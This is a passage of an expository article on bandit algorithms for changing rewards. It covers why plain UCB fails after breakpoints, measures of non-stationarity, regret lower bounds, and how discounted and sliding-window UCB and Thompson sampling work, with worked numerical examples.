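# Discounted and sliding-window algorithms for bandits with changing rewards or preferences

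## Repeated choice when the best option can change

In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options and learns only from the results of their own choices. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces K machines with unknown payouts, plays one at a time and sees only what that machine pays. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson on drug testing and credits Robbins with its general form in 1952. Researchers have since used bandit problems to model clinical trials, pricing, packet routing and online advertising.

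Most of the classical theory assumes that payout distributions never change. Plain UCB, an older algorithm, works very well under that assumption but can fail badly after a single change. Discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB modify it to handle changing payouts. Discounted UCB gives observations less weight as they age, and sliding-window UCB discards every observation older than a fixed number of rounds.

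### Arms, rounds and regret

An online service might answer questions in one of three styles: a short answer, a detailed answer, or a numbered list of steps. It picks one style for each question, and the user marks the answer as helpful or not. Nobody finds out whether that user would have found the other two styles helpful.

Each style is an *arm*, each question is a *round*, and the total number of rounds is the *horizon*, T. A helpful answer earns a reward of 1 and an unhelpful one earns 0, so a style's average reward is the share of users who find it helpful. Suppose the averages are 0.7 for short answers, 0.6 for detailed ones and 0.4 for lists. An arm's *gap* is the best average minus its own, which is 0.1 for detailed answers and 0.3 for lists.

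The service does not have these numbers. If it settles early on the style that did best in the first few rounds, it may settle on the wrong one, but if it keeps trying all three, it keeps giving people worse answers than it could. *Regret* measures this loss as the expected total reward of the best arm minus the expected total reward of the learner's choices. When the averages stay fixed, regret is the sum over all arms of the arm's gap times the expected number of rounds spent on it. A service that uses lists 500 times and detailed answers 1,000 times has a regret of 500 × 0.3 + 1,000 × 0.1 = 250 helpful answers.

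A bandit problem is *stationary* if each arm's average reward stays fixed. The same arm is then best in every round, so it makes sense to compare the learner with one fixed arm. Suppose instead that short answers have an average reward of 0.8 in the first half of the horizon and 0.2 in the second half, while detailed answers have the reverse. Using either style throughout earns 0.5 per round on average. A service that always gives short answers therefore has zero regret against the best fixed arm, even though its answers are unhelpful to four users in five during the second half. Switching from short to detailed answers at the midpoint would earn 0.8 per round on average, which over 100,000 rounds is 30,000 more helpful answers.

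*Dynamic regret* is the difference between the highest average reward available in each round and the average reward of the arm the learner chose, summed over all rounds. Besbes and colleagues point out that the gap in total reward between the best fixed arm and the best arm in each round can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so small regret against the best fixed arm does not guarantee small dynamic regret. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) defines an intermediate benchmark with a switch budget, which limits how many times the benchmark can change arms. It ranges from the best fixed arm, when no switches are allowed, to the best arm in every round, when switches are unlimited.

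### UCB when nothing changes

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. In the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, call UCB1, the learner tries every arm once. From then on, in round t, it picks the arm with the largest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has chosen that arm. The sum is the arm's *index*, and the square root is its *confidence bonus*. At round 1,000 an arm with 25 trials has a bonus of about 0.74, and an arm with 400 trials has one of about 0.19. So an arm can reach the top in two ways, by having done well or by having had few trials, and as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) puts it, either is a good reason to choose it.

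In the proof, UCB1 can pick a worse arm only if the best arm's measured average is below its true average by more than its bonus, the worse arm's measured average is above its true average by more than its bonus, or the worse arm has had so few trials that twice its bonus still exceeds the gap. Auer and colleagues use the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality to show that, for any given numbers of trials, each of the first two cases has a probability of at most 1/t⁴ in round t. These probabilities shrink so fast that their sum over all rounds and possible trial counts is only a small constant. The third case cannot occur once the worse arm has had 8 ln T / gap² trials, because twice its bonus is then no larger than the gap.

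The regret of UCB1 is therefore at most the sum, over the worse arms, of 8 ln T / gap, plus a constant that does not depend on T. For the three answer styles, the bound is about 980 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,480 after a million. Choosing a style at random would give a regret of about 133,000 over a million rounds. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, so no method can do fundamentally better. Later work has only reduced the constants. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a slightly smaller bonus and gets 6 in place of 8.

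Auer and colleagues note that their theorem does not need independent rewards. It holds even when rewards are dependent between arms or within one arm, as long as each arm's expected reward, given its past, stays the same. The bonus measures only the chance variation of a sample around a fixed average. If the average itself changes, the bonus does not account for the error this adds to the estimate.

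### How one change defeats UCB

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) reports a simulation of UCB with three arms and 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 has an average reward of 0.5 throughout, and arm 2 has 0.3. Arm 3 has 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it jumps to 0.9. A round at which the reward distributions jump is a *breakpoint*. UCB adapted quickly to the first breakpoint because it had rarely tried arm 3, so that arm's bonus was still large. After the second breakpoint, it took a very long time to return to arm 1.

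The delay occurs because old rewards still count toward an arm's average. If arm 3 has collected 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, it needs about 8,000 more averaging 0.4 before its overall average falls to 0.5, but only 5,000 rounds remain. The bonuses shorten the delay, though not by much when both arms have been tried thousands of times.

Garivier and Moulines also prove that any method with logarithmic regret in the stationary case, including UCB, has regret at least of order T / ln T on some problem with two breakpoints. UCB samples a clearly worse arm only about ln T times over the whole horizon, so there are long stretches in which it rarely samples that arm. If the arm becomes the best one during such a stretch and then drops back, UCB misses the change.

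In that argument, the learner misses the change because it has stopped looking. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows a larger loss from a different mechanism, *belief inertia*, in which observations from before a change fix a ranking of the arms that the algorithm can overturn only with a lot of new evidence. For example, an algorithm that tries each arm a set number of times and then commits permanently to the winner loses at least (1−1/K)T if the rewards are swapped when it commits. An algorithm that picks at random in a fixed fraction of rounds, and otherwise picks the arm with the best average, loses at least T/8 whatever that fraction is.

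UCB is harder to make fail, because its bonuses are designed to prevent this kind of premature commitment. The following construction uses deterministic rewards and the version of UCB that knows the horizon, with ln T in the bonus in place of ln t.

1. For the first K × c rounds every arm pays 0. All averages are 0, so only the bonuses matter, and UCB always picks an arm with the fewest trials. After K × c rounds each arm has had exactly c trials, and all the indices are equal.
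2. At the breakpoint, arm 1 starts to pay 1 and every other arm starts to pay a small amount, Δ. Nothing in the learner's record has changed yet, so it breaks the tie at random. With probability 1−1/K it picks one of the poor arms.
3. That arm now pays Δ, where all the earlier evidence was 0. Its average rises a little and its bonus falls a little. If Δ is large enough, the average rises by more than the bonus falls, so the poor arm has the highest index and UCB picks it again. The untouched arms, arm 1 among them, keep the index they had.

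"Large enough" means Δ ≥ √(2 ln T / c), which is exactly the size of the bonus at the breakpoint. With Δ equal to that value, a line of algebra shows that after x further draws the poor arm leads every other arm by

√(2 ln T / (c+x)) × (1 − √(c / (c+x))),

which is positive for every x from 1 upwards. So the lead never disappears, and UCB never tries arm 1 again.

With three answer styles, T = 100,000 and c = 2,500, the breakpoint comes after 7,500 rounds and Δ is about 0.096. Short answers now please every user, while the other two styles each please about one user in ten. To match the noiseless construction, those two styles would instead earn a constant rating of 0.096. The tie-break happens to select detailed answers.

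| Detailed answers given since the change | Average | Bonus | Index | Index of short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09597 | 0.09597 | 0.09597 |
| 1 | 0.00004 | 0.09595 | 0.09599 | 0.09597 |
| 2,500 | 0.04799 | 0.06786 | 0.11585 | 0.09597 |
| 92,499 (last round) | 0.09344 | 0.01557 | 0.10901 | 0.09597 |

A difference in the fifth decimal place triggers the lock, which adds about 0.904 to the regret in each of the 92,500 remaining rounds, or about 83,600 in total. The lock happens with probability 2/3, so the expected regret is about 55,700.

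The adversary's choice of c involves a trade-off. A longer opening phase shrinks the bonuses, which allows a smaller Δ and so a larger loss per round, but it leaves fewer rounds in which to lose. Mendelson and Tadmor balance the two effects with c of order (T√(ln T)/K)^(2/3) and prove that whenever T > 32 K ln T, the regret of UCB exceeds (3/10)(1−1/K)T on some problem with a single breakpoint. For three arms, the condition holds from about 620 rounds on, and the bound is T/5. The fraction 3/10 has to hold even at the shortest horizons allowed, so the bound is loose for longer ones. At T = 100,000, their sharper formula gives about 54,000, close to the figure above.

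The same bound holds for the version of UCB with ln t. The bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing in that version, so UCB eventually returns to every arm, but the return may be after round T. The same c and Δ keep the poor arm ahead through round T.

This worst case is artificial, since the rewards have no noise, no arm gives any reward at first, and there is a perfect tie. UCB won't necessarily lose half of its reward on a typical problem with one change, and the simulation above is a better guide to that case. But the construction shows that UCB can have no guarantee much better than "linear in T" once a single breakpoint is possible. Too little exploration of arm 1 before the change doesn't explain the failure, because UCB had tried it exactly as often as the others (2,500 times in the example). UCB avoids arm 1 after the change because of those 2,500 zeros, which were all correct when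 it collected them. The problem itself isn't hard. Mendelson and Tadmor note that EXP3.S, a randomised algorithm designed to compete with changing sequences of arms, keeps its regret to order √(KT ln(KT)) on every problem with at most one breakpoint.

Discarding old zeros can address this problem, but Mendelson and Tadmor prove that forgetting at a fixed rate through a sliding window causes its own loss.

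### Why forgetting is harder for a bandit

Ordinary forecasting has the same difficulty with old data, but it is milder. A weather forecaster with several models can compare all of them with the actual weather every evening, so she gets evidence that a different model has become the best even if she has not been using it. The answering service gets evidence about a style only by using it on someone.

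*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) gives a method that, when the learner sees the results of all the options, has low regret on every stretch of rounds against the best fixed choice for that stretch. The method runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, each on its own block of rounds, with block lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and follows the copies that have done well recently. Only about log t copies run at round t, and the regret on a stretch of length L is of order √L, up to logarithmic factors.

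They prove that no algorithm comes close with bandit feedback, even with two arms. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, arm B always pays 0, and a learner's regret is at most 250 over 100,000 rounds. The learner then tries B at most 500 times on average. If we divide the rounds into 1,000 blocks of 100, there is at least one block where the learner tries B half a time or less on average, so with probability at least one half it doesn't try B there at all. Now suppose B pays 1 during that block only. In at least half of the runs, the learner sees no change, stays with A and loses 0.5 in each of the 100 rounds, so its expected regret on the block is at least a quarter of the block's length. A learner with smaller regret on the original problem tries B less often, so it can miss a change over a longer block. If that regret is of order ln T, the block's length is of order T / ln T, which is the rate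 that Garivier and Moulines found for UCB.

The cause is the missing feedback and little else. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible*, let the learner query two arms per round instead of one, and the impossibility disappears: their algorithm has regret of order √(KL), up to logarithmic factors, on every stretch of length L. (Two queries reveal two rewards, which is more than a learner gets from pairwise comparisons, where it sees only which of two options won.)

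Low regret on every stretch is hard to achieve, but a bandit learner that gives up this goal can still do well over the whole horizon. Daniely and colleagues mention one that competes with any strategy that switches arms at most m times, with regret of order √(mKT), again up to logarithms. Besbes and colleagues describe the tradeoff such a learner faces. Estimates from few past observations are noisy, while estimates from many may be out of date. A forecaster faces only this tradeoff, but a bandit learner that discards its record of an unused arm must also play the arm again to replace it. If the arm is still a poor one, each new observation adds the full gap to the regret. How often the arm is worth replaying depends on how much the rewards change.

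## Measuring how much the best option moves

How long a learner should keep old feedback depends on how fast the rewards change. Researchers measure the amount of change in several ways, and on the same problem one measure can be very small while another is very large. In the formulas below, μₜ(a) is the average reward of arm a in round t.

### Four measures of change

The *number of breakpoints*, S, is the number of rounds t from 2 to T in which

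μₜ(a) ≠ μₜ₋₁(a) for at least one arm a.

A reward distribution can change while its average stays the same, unless the rewards are only 0 or 1, in which case the average determines the distribution. The number of *best-arm changes* is a stricter count that includes only the rounds in which a different arm becomes the best.

Neither count depends on the size of a change. The *total variation* does:

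∑ₜ₌₂ᵀ maxₐ |μₜ(a) − μₜ₋₁(a)|.

A *variation budget*, V, caps the total change in the arms' mean rewards over the horizon. Each round adds only the largest change in any single arm's mean since the previous round, so if ten arms all move by 0.1 in the same round, the total grows by 0.1, not 1.

Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, define a measure that depends on how much regret the changes cause. Let δₜ(a) be the gap of arm a in round t. The arm has *significant regret* on the rounds from s₁ to s₂ if

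δₛ₁(a) + … + δₛ₂(a) ≥ √(K(s₂ − s₁)).

The right-hand side is roughly a learner's worst-case regret over that many rounds even if nothing changes. An arm whose regret stays below this threshold on every stretch of rounds is therefore safe to keep playing. A *significant shift* happens at the first round by which every arm has had significant regret on some stretch since the previous shift (or since round 1). An arm with a constant gap δ reaches the threshold after about K/δ² rounds.

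In the three-arm, 10,000-round simulation of Garivier and Moulines from the previous section, only arm 3 changes, from 0.4 to 0.9 at round 3,000 and back at round 5,000. S is therefore 2, the best arm changes twice, and the total variation is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Arms 2 and 3 have significant regret well before round 3,000. Arm 1 stays at 0.5, so its gap is 0.4 from that round on. After 18 rounds its regret of 7.2 exceeds √51 ≈ 7.1, which gives a significant shift at round 3,017. After round 5,000 arm 3 is only 0.1 behind, so the second shift comes 299 rounds after the breakpoint.

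Three variations on this history, with the same K and T, make the measures disagree:

- *Moving loser.* Arm 1 stays at 0.9 and arm 2 at 0.3, while arm 3 alternates between 0.2 and 0.7 every ten rounds.
- *Slow drift.* Arms 1 and 2 stay at 0.5 and 0.3, and arm 3 climbs from 0.4 to 0.6 in steps of 0.00002 per round, passing arm 1 about halfway.
- *Short bursts.* Arms 1 and 2 stay at 0.5 and 0.3. Arm 3 is at 0.4 but jumps to 0.9 for ten rounds in every thousand.

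| History | Breakpoints S | Best-arm changes | Total variation | Significant shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump and return | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Moving loser | 999 | 0 | 499.5 | 0 |
| Slow drift | 9,999 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Short bursts | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

In the moving-loser example, the total variation is large although the best arm never changes. Suk and Kpotufe point out that the variation in such cases can grow in proportion to T. In the slow drift, nearly every round is a breakpoint, but the changes add up to only 0.2. The short bursts change the best arm 20 times, but a learner that always plays arm 1 loses only 4 per burst, which is below the threshold of √27 ≈ 5.2.

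### The best achievable regret for S breakpoints

If a learner knows only that a problem has at most S breakpoints, the smallest regret it can guarantee on all such problems is of order √(SKT), up to logarithmic factors. (With no breakpoints it is √(KT), so √((S+1)KT) covers both cases.)

The lower bound comes from cutting the horizon into S+1 equal stretches and putting an unrelated stationary problem in each. Any learner can incur regret of about √(Kn) on a stationary problem of n rounds, because the gap may be around √(K/n), which is too small to detect in n rounds but large enough to produce that much regret. Each stretch has T/(S+1) rounds, so the total regret is about (S+1) × √(KT/(S+1)) = √((S+1)KT). EXP3.S, the randomised algorithm from the previous section, matches this up to a logarithmic factor when S is known in advance.

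This argument relies on tiny gaps. With fixed gaps and no breakpoints, UCB's regret grows only like ln T, but Garivier and Moulines prove that large gaps don't help in this way when there are a few breakpoints. Their T / ln T bound from the previous section is one case of a general trade-off. If a poor arm of a stationary problem becomes the best during one randomly placed stretch, a learner's regret is at least CT/R, where R is its regret on the original problem and C depends on the reward distributions but not on T. So the learner's regret is at least √(CT) on one of the two problems, however large the gaps are.

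### Why a variation budget costs T^(2/3)

For a variation budget V between 1/K and T/K, Besbes and colleagues show that every learner has regret of at least order (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) on some problem within the budget. They prove this by constructing a problem with 0/1 rewards in which the best arm keeps changing before the learner can reliably identify it.

1. Cut the horizon into batches of L rounds.
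2. At the start of each batch, draw one arm at random. It pays 1/2 + ε on average during that batch, and all the others pay 1/2. The draws are independent, so nothing that the learner finds out in one batch helps it in the next.
3. Choose ε just too small for the learner to find the good arm in time. To see how small that is, consider first a batch without a good arm. The learner plays each arm L/K times on average. Now raise one arm's average by ε. The learner can notice this only through that arm's own rewards, and n rewards can shift the share of the batch that it spends on the arm by at most about ε√n. With n = L/K and ε = ¼√(K/L), the shift is about a quarter. Averaged over which arm is good, the learner therefore spends at most about 1/K + 1/4 of the batch on the good arm. Even with only two arms, this leaves about a quarter of the batch on worse ones.
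4. Each of those rounds loses ε, so a batch costs at least about εL/4 = √(KL)/16.
5. Count the variation. At the boundary between two batches one arm falls by ε and another rises by ε, which adds ε to the sum, or the draw selects the same arm again and adds nothing. All the batches together use at most εT/L = T√K / (4L^(3/2)). This equals V when L = K^(1/3) · (T/4V)^(2/3).
6. Multiply the T/L batches by the cost of each. The total is (T/16)√(K/L), which for this L comes to a little under 0.1 × (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

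Shorter batches would increase the learner's total regret, but they would need more variation than the budget allows. Besbes and colleagues take ε = √(K/L), four times the value above. The last line of their 2014 proof then subtracts about 0.54 from 0.5, which gives a negative number, so the constant they state doesn't follow. The smaller ε fixes this without changing the rate.

For the three answer styles with T = 100,000 and V = 1, the batches are about 1,230 rounds long and ε is about 0.012. In each batch, one style satisfies 51.2% of users and the others satisfy 50%. Telling those rates apart takes several thousand trials of a single style, so each batch ends long before the best style could be identified. Over all 100,000 rounds, the best sequence of styles would give roughly 51,200 helpful answers, and any learner would give at least about 300 fewer.

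Besbes and colleagues attain this rate, up to a factor of (ln K)^(1/3), with a method that restarts at fixed intervals. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that versions of UCB with periodic resets, a sliding window or a discount factor are also order-optimal. All of these methods require V in advance, but later methods do not.

The best achievable regret is of order √T with a constant number of breakpoints and of order T^(2/3), which is larger, with a constant variation budget V. The difference arises because a fixed V still allows the number of changes to grow with the horizon. The lower-bound construction has about T^(1/3) batches, and the best option's advantage within each batch shrinks as T grows. If V itself grows like T^β, the best achievable regret grows like T^((2+β)/3), which is linear in T when β = 1.

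### Which measure to use

Suppose S breakpoints each move the averages by d, so that V = Sd. Then √(SKT) is the smaller rate when d exceeds √(SK/T), and (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) is smaller otherwise. About T/S rounds separate two breakpoints, so √(SK/T) is also roughly the smallest gap that a learner can detect between them. S therefore describes the problem better when the jumps are large enough to detect, as when a radio channel opens or closes, and V is better for gradual drift, such as a slow change in taste. The hard problem of Besbes and colleagues lies at the boundary, where the two rates agree up to a constant.

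For the four histories, the rates come out as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| History | √((S+1)KT) | √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Same as the first column, with significant shifts in place of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump and return | 300 | 840 | 300 |
| Moving loser | 5,500 | 5,500 | 170 |
| Slow drift | 17,000 | 560 | 240 |
| Short bursts | 790 | 1,600 | 170 |

The 17,000 for the slow drift is more than the number of rounds, so S gives no information there. V overstates the difficulty of the jump and return, because a budget of 1 would also allow the many tiny changes of the worst case. V also doesn't depend on when the changes happen. Besbes and colleagues illustrate a budget of 3 with two arms that trade places in smooth waves, once over the whole horizon and once squeezed into its first third. In the second version, the arms stay fixed with a gap of 1 for the remaining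 two thirds of the rounds, but the guarantee is the same.

Counting best-arm changes corrects the mistake on the moving loser, but not on the short bursts, where the count is 790, the same as S. It also overstates the difficulty when two nearly equal arms keep swapping places, since it hardly matters which of them the learner plays. Counting significant shifts handles both cases. There are never more significant shifts than best-arm changes, and Suk and Kpotufe prove a bound of order √((shifts+1)KT), up to logarithms, for an algorithm that does not know when or how often the shifts occur. In practice, though, a service can't count significant shifts without knowing every arm's average in every round, whereas it may be able to guess S from roughly how often its product changes.

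Suk and Kpotufe also show that their bound implies the one for V. If a phase of n rounds ends in a significant shift, the arm that is best at the end had significant regret at some point in the phase, so in some round its average reward was at least √(K/n) below that of the best arm. The averages must have moved by an amount of that order for it to catch up, so each completed phase accounts for at least about √(K/n) of the variation. Because the total variation is at most V, this limits how many phases there can be and how short they are. Adding up the √(Kn) regret of each phase then gives √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

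*Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (Liu, Baudry and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general way to convert a guarantee against switching sequences into one that depends on V, for problems where the options form a continuous space. In the case of K arms, suppose a learner has regret of order √(mKT) against every sequence of arms that is constant on m equal blocks, however the rewards change within the blocks. The best such sequence loses at most order V × T/m compared with the best arm in every round, because the averages can drift only so far during a block of T/m rounds. The total is √(mKT) + VT/m, and choosing m = (V²T/K)^(1/3) makes both terms equal to (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The reverse conversion does not hold in general, so a guarantee against switching sequences is stronger. Liu and colleagues also use the *path length*, the total distance that the best option moves through the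 space, which has no counterpart for separate arms.

### What changes when rewards are less noisy

The lower bound for V depends on noise. The learner in the construction can't find the good arm because it has to tell a 51.2% chance of reward from a 50% chance using random outcomes. If rewards were exact, one trial of each arm per batch would be enough. Few researchers had used this dependence on noise before *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2024), which names only one earlier paper, from 2016, that exploits reward variance in a changing bandit problem.

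Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, works out how the best achievable regret depends on both quantities. Let Q be a cap on the sum, over all rounds, of the largest reward variance of any arm. For V of at least 1, the best achievable regret is

(KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KVT),

or T if that is smaller, up to one logarithmic factor and for a learner that knows Q and V. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so Q is at most T/4, and at that value the first term gives back the rate of Besbes and colleagues. Without noise only √(KVT) remains. For three arms, 100,000 rounds and V = 1, it is about 550, against about 3,100 for the noisy rate.

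That remaining term is the regret from checking on arms that may have improved while the learner was not using them. In the noise-free case, a simple method attains it. At the start of every block of H rounds, the learner tries each arm once, then plays the arm that did best for the rest of the block. The trials add at most about KT/H to the regret. In each later round of a block, the chosen arm can be worse than the best arm by at most twice the variation in that block, which adds at most 2HV over all blocks. The two bounds are equal at H = √(KT/(2V)), where their sum is 2√(2KVT).

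If V is below 1, checking adds even less regret. After one noise-free trial of each arm, an arm that is more than 2V behind the leader can never become the best, because no average can move by more than V over the whole horizon. The learner can drop that arm permanently, and every remaining arm has a gap of at most 4V from then on. Zhang shows that the best achievable regret is then of order K + V√(KT). Dropping arms permanently is safe only because the learner is given V. If the true variation is larger than that value, the learner may permanently drop an arm that later becomes the best.

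## Running discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB

Both algorithms pick the arm with the largest index, as plain UCB does, and change only how much each past reward counts. *Discounted UCB*, a set of 2006 workshop slides by Kocsis and Szepesvári, presented the discounted version with experiments but no regret bound. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*, the 2011 version of a 2008 paper by Garivier and Moulines, added the sliding window and analysed both methods.

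### The two procedures

Sliding-window UCB has a window of τ rounds. Before each choice, the learner looks only at the last τ rounds and computes for every arm a

- the count N(a), the number of those rounds in which it chose a,
- the average M(a), the sum of the rewards from those rounds divided by N(a),
- the index M(a) + B√(ξ ln min(t, τ) / N(a)).

B is the largest possible reward, which is 1 for yes-or-no feedback. The constant ξ controls how much the algorithm explores. Garivier and Moulines's regret bound requires ξ above 1/2, and UCB1's bonus corresponds to ξ = 2.

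1. In rounds 1 to K, try each arm once.
2. In every later round, play the arm with the largest index. If an arm has no plays left in the window, its average is 0/0, so treat its index as infinite and play it at once.
3. Store the arm and its reward, and delete the entry that is now more than τ rounds old.

With τ = T nothing ever leaves the window, and the method is plain UCB.

Discounted UCB starts in the same way but gives every past round a weight. The latest round has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. The count N(a) is the total weight of the rounds in which the learner chose a, and M(a) is the weighted sum of their rewards divided by N(a). The index is

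M(a) + 2B√(ξ ln n / N(a)), where n is the sum of N(a) over all arms.

The learner keeps two numbers per arm, the discounted count and the discounted reward total, so it doesn't have to recompute these sums. After each round it multiplies both numbers by γ for every arm, including the ones it did not play. It then adds 1 to the played arm's count and the new reward to that arm's total.

The extra factor of 2 comes from the analysis. A discounted average can be wrong because of noise and because rewards from before the last breakpoint still have some weight. Garivier and Moulines exclude the rounds after each breakpoint until the error from old rewards is at most half the bonus, which leaves the other half to cover the noise. A sliding window doesn't need this allowance, because τ rounds after a breakpoint it contains no old rewards. A bonus that is twice as large needs four times as many observations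 to shrink to the same size.

Kocsis and Szepesvári used a different bonus, √(max(M(1−M), 0.002) · ln n / N). For rewards of 0 or 1, M(1−M) is the variance, so an arm whose average is close to 0 or 1 gets a small bonus, and the floor of 0.002 keeps that bonus from reaching zero. The name "discounted UCB" therefore refers to two algorithms that can behave differently on the same data.

### Nine rounds by hand

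Suppose a service used arm B in rounds 1 to 3 and failed each time. It then used arm A in rounds 4 to 9, with results 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, in order. All three methods use this log to choose an arm for round 10, with ξ = 0.6.

For arm A, the full average is 3/6 = 0.5. A window of 3 contains only the three zeros, so its average is 0. With γ = 0.8, the weights, oldest first, are 0.328, 0.410, 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1, and their sum, 3.69, is the effective count. The three successes have a total weight of 1.25, so the discounted average is 1.25/3.69 ≈ 0.34. Arm B's three failures are older, so their total weight is only 0.64.

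| Method | Arm A: average + bonus | Arm B: average + bonus | Choice for round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain UCB | 0.500 + 0.469 = 0.969 | 0 + 0.663 = 0.663 | A |
| Sliding window, τ = 3 | 0 + 0.469 = 0.469 | no plays left, so infinite | B |
| Discounted, γ = 0.8 | 0.339 + 0.976 = 1.315 | 0 + 2.345 = 2.345 | B |

Plain UCB stays with A because the early successes still count in full. If A keeps failing, plain UCB plays it four more times before returning to B in round 14.

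The forgetting methods pick B even though it has never succeeded, because they give little or no weight to their evidence about it. The choice depends on the bonus as well as on the discounting. With the bonus of Kocsis and Szepesvári and the same γ, discounted UCB stays with A, whose index is 0.64. B's index is only 0.07 because its average of 0 reduces its variance term to the floor.

Now suppose B succeeds every time from round 10 on. The sliding-window learner plays B in rounds 10, 11 and 12. By then A has left the window, so the learner has to try A in round 13, despite B's perfect recent record. The discounted learner plays B for five rounds and returns to A in round 15. Both memories are far too short for practical use, but they show that a learner that forgets keeps losing reward by retrying poor arms.

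### How a neglected arm comes back

In plain UCB, the bonus of an unused arm grows only in proportion to √(ln t). The bonus doubles when ln t quadruples, so for an arm last played at round 1,000, this happens at round 10¹². In discounted UCB, the arm's count shrinks by the factor γ every round, so its bonus grows exponentially. With γ = 0.99, the bonus doubles about every 138 rounds.

Discounting does not change the average of an unused arm, because the arm's reward total and count shrink by the same factor. Arm A's average stays at 0.34 from round 10 to round 14 while its count falls from 3.69 to 1.21, and the algorithm returns to the arm only because its bonus grows. With a sliding window, an unused arm's average can change as well as its bonus, because its older results drop out before its newer ones.

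An arm rarely drops out of a long window. With τ = 1,214 and ξ = 0.6, an arm with one play left in the window has a bonus of about 2.06, while the index of an arm with many plays in the window is at most a little above 1. The learner therefore normally replays the neglected arm before its last result expires. Arms with no plays in the window are mainly a problem when the window is short or there are many arms.

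*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), a system for playing Atari games, is an example of the second kind. It uses a simplified sliding-window UCB to choose one of 32 arms, each a different way of playing, for each game. The rewards are non-stationary because the system is learning to play at the same time. The algorithm drops the logarithm from the bonus and picks an arm at random half of the time. Its window is 160 games, an average of five plays per arm. The random choices alone would miss any given arm for 160 games in a row about 8% of the time, so an implementation still needs a rule for arms with no plays in the window.

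### Comparing a window with a discount factor

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the usual rule for translating between the methods is that a discount factor γ corresponds to a window of τ ≈ 1/(1−γ) rounds. For example, γ = 0.99 corresponds to a window of 100 rounds, and γ = 0.9975 to one of 400.

The rule gives the two algorithms the same total weight, but they distribute it differently over past rounds. If the learner plays the same arm for a long time before and after a breakpoint, then with a window of 400, rewards from before the breakpoint make up half the weight in the arm's average 200 rounds after the breakpoint and none of it after 400. With γ = 0.9975, they still make up 61% after 200 rounds, 37% after 400 and 5% after 1,200.

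In return for this slower forgetting, discounting gives a less noisy average. The noise in a weighted average depends on the squared weights, and by that measure discounting averages over (1+γ)/(1−γ) observations, or nearly 2/(1−γ). A window of that length also has the same average age of observation, so a window of 800 matches γ = 0.9975 more closely in noise and staleness. The bonus of discounted UCB doesn't account for the lower noise. In the example, A's effective count was 3.69, but its average was only as noisy as that of about 5.3 equally weighted results. In a 2011 talk, Garivier and Moulines listed a bonus based on the squared weights as a possible alternative.

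Discounted UCB stores two numbers per arm however long its memory is, while sliding-window UCB has to store the last τ choices and rewards. According to the documentation of SMPyBandits, a Python library of bandit algorithms, its sliding-window policy needs extra memory of order τ and constant extra time per round. The difference in storage is trivial for one learner. But if a service runs a separate three-armed bandit for each of a million users, with a memory of 1,000 rounds, it has to store up to a billion results with sliding-window UCB and six million numbers with discounted UCB.

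The discounted index also changes smoothly. In a sliding window, a result counts fully for τ rounds and then not at all, so the ranking of two arms can flip in a round with no surprising feedback, just because an old success left the window. A window does, however, make it easy to identify exactly which data produced a decision.

### Thompson sampling with fading beliefs

Thompson sampling is the main alternative to UCB for stationary problems. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the arm with the highest draw. For yes-or-no rewards, the distribution is usually a Beta distribution, which depends only on the numbers of successes and failures. To limit the influence of old results, the learner can count only those from the last τ rounds, or multiply both counts by γ every round. The distribution of an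 arm that has not been played recently then widens, and high draws from it become more common.

In the nine-round log, starting from a uniform distribution for each arm, ordinary Thompson sampling has about an 11% chance of picking B in round 10. The chance is 80% with a window of 3 and about 46% with γ = 0.8. If an arm has no plays left in the window, its distribution returns to uniform, so the algorithm never divides by zero.

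Raj and Kalyani proposed a discounted version in 2017. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that it performed well in experiments with γ = 0.75, though without a theoretical guarantee for that value. This γ amounts to a memory of four rounds, which makes sense only if the rewards change very fast.

### The simulations

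Garivier and Moulines tested both methods on the three-arm, 10,000-round problem from the first section, in which arm 3 pays 0.9 instead of 0.4 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. They compared four algorithms:

- plain UCB with ξ = 1/2,
- EXP3.S, with parameters that used the knowledge that there were two breakpoints,
- discounted UCB with ξ = 0.6 and γ = 1 − 1/(4√T) = 0.9975,
- sliding-window UCB with ξ = 0.6 and τ = 4√(T ln T) ≈ 1,214.

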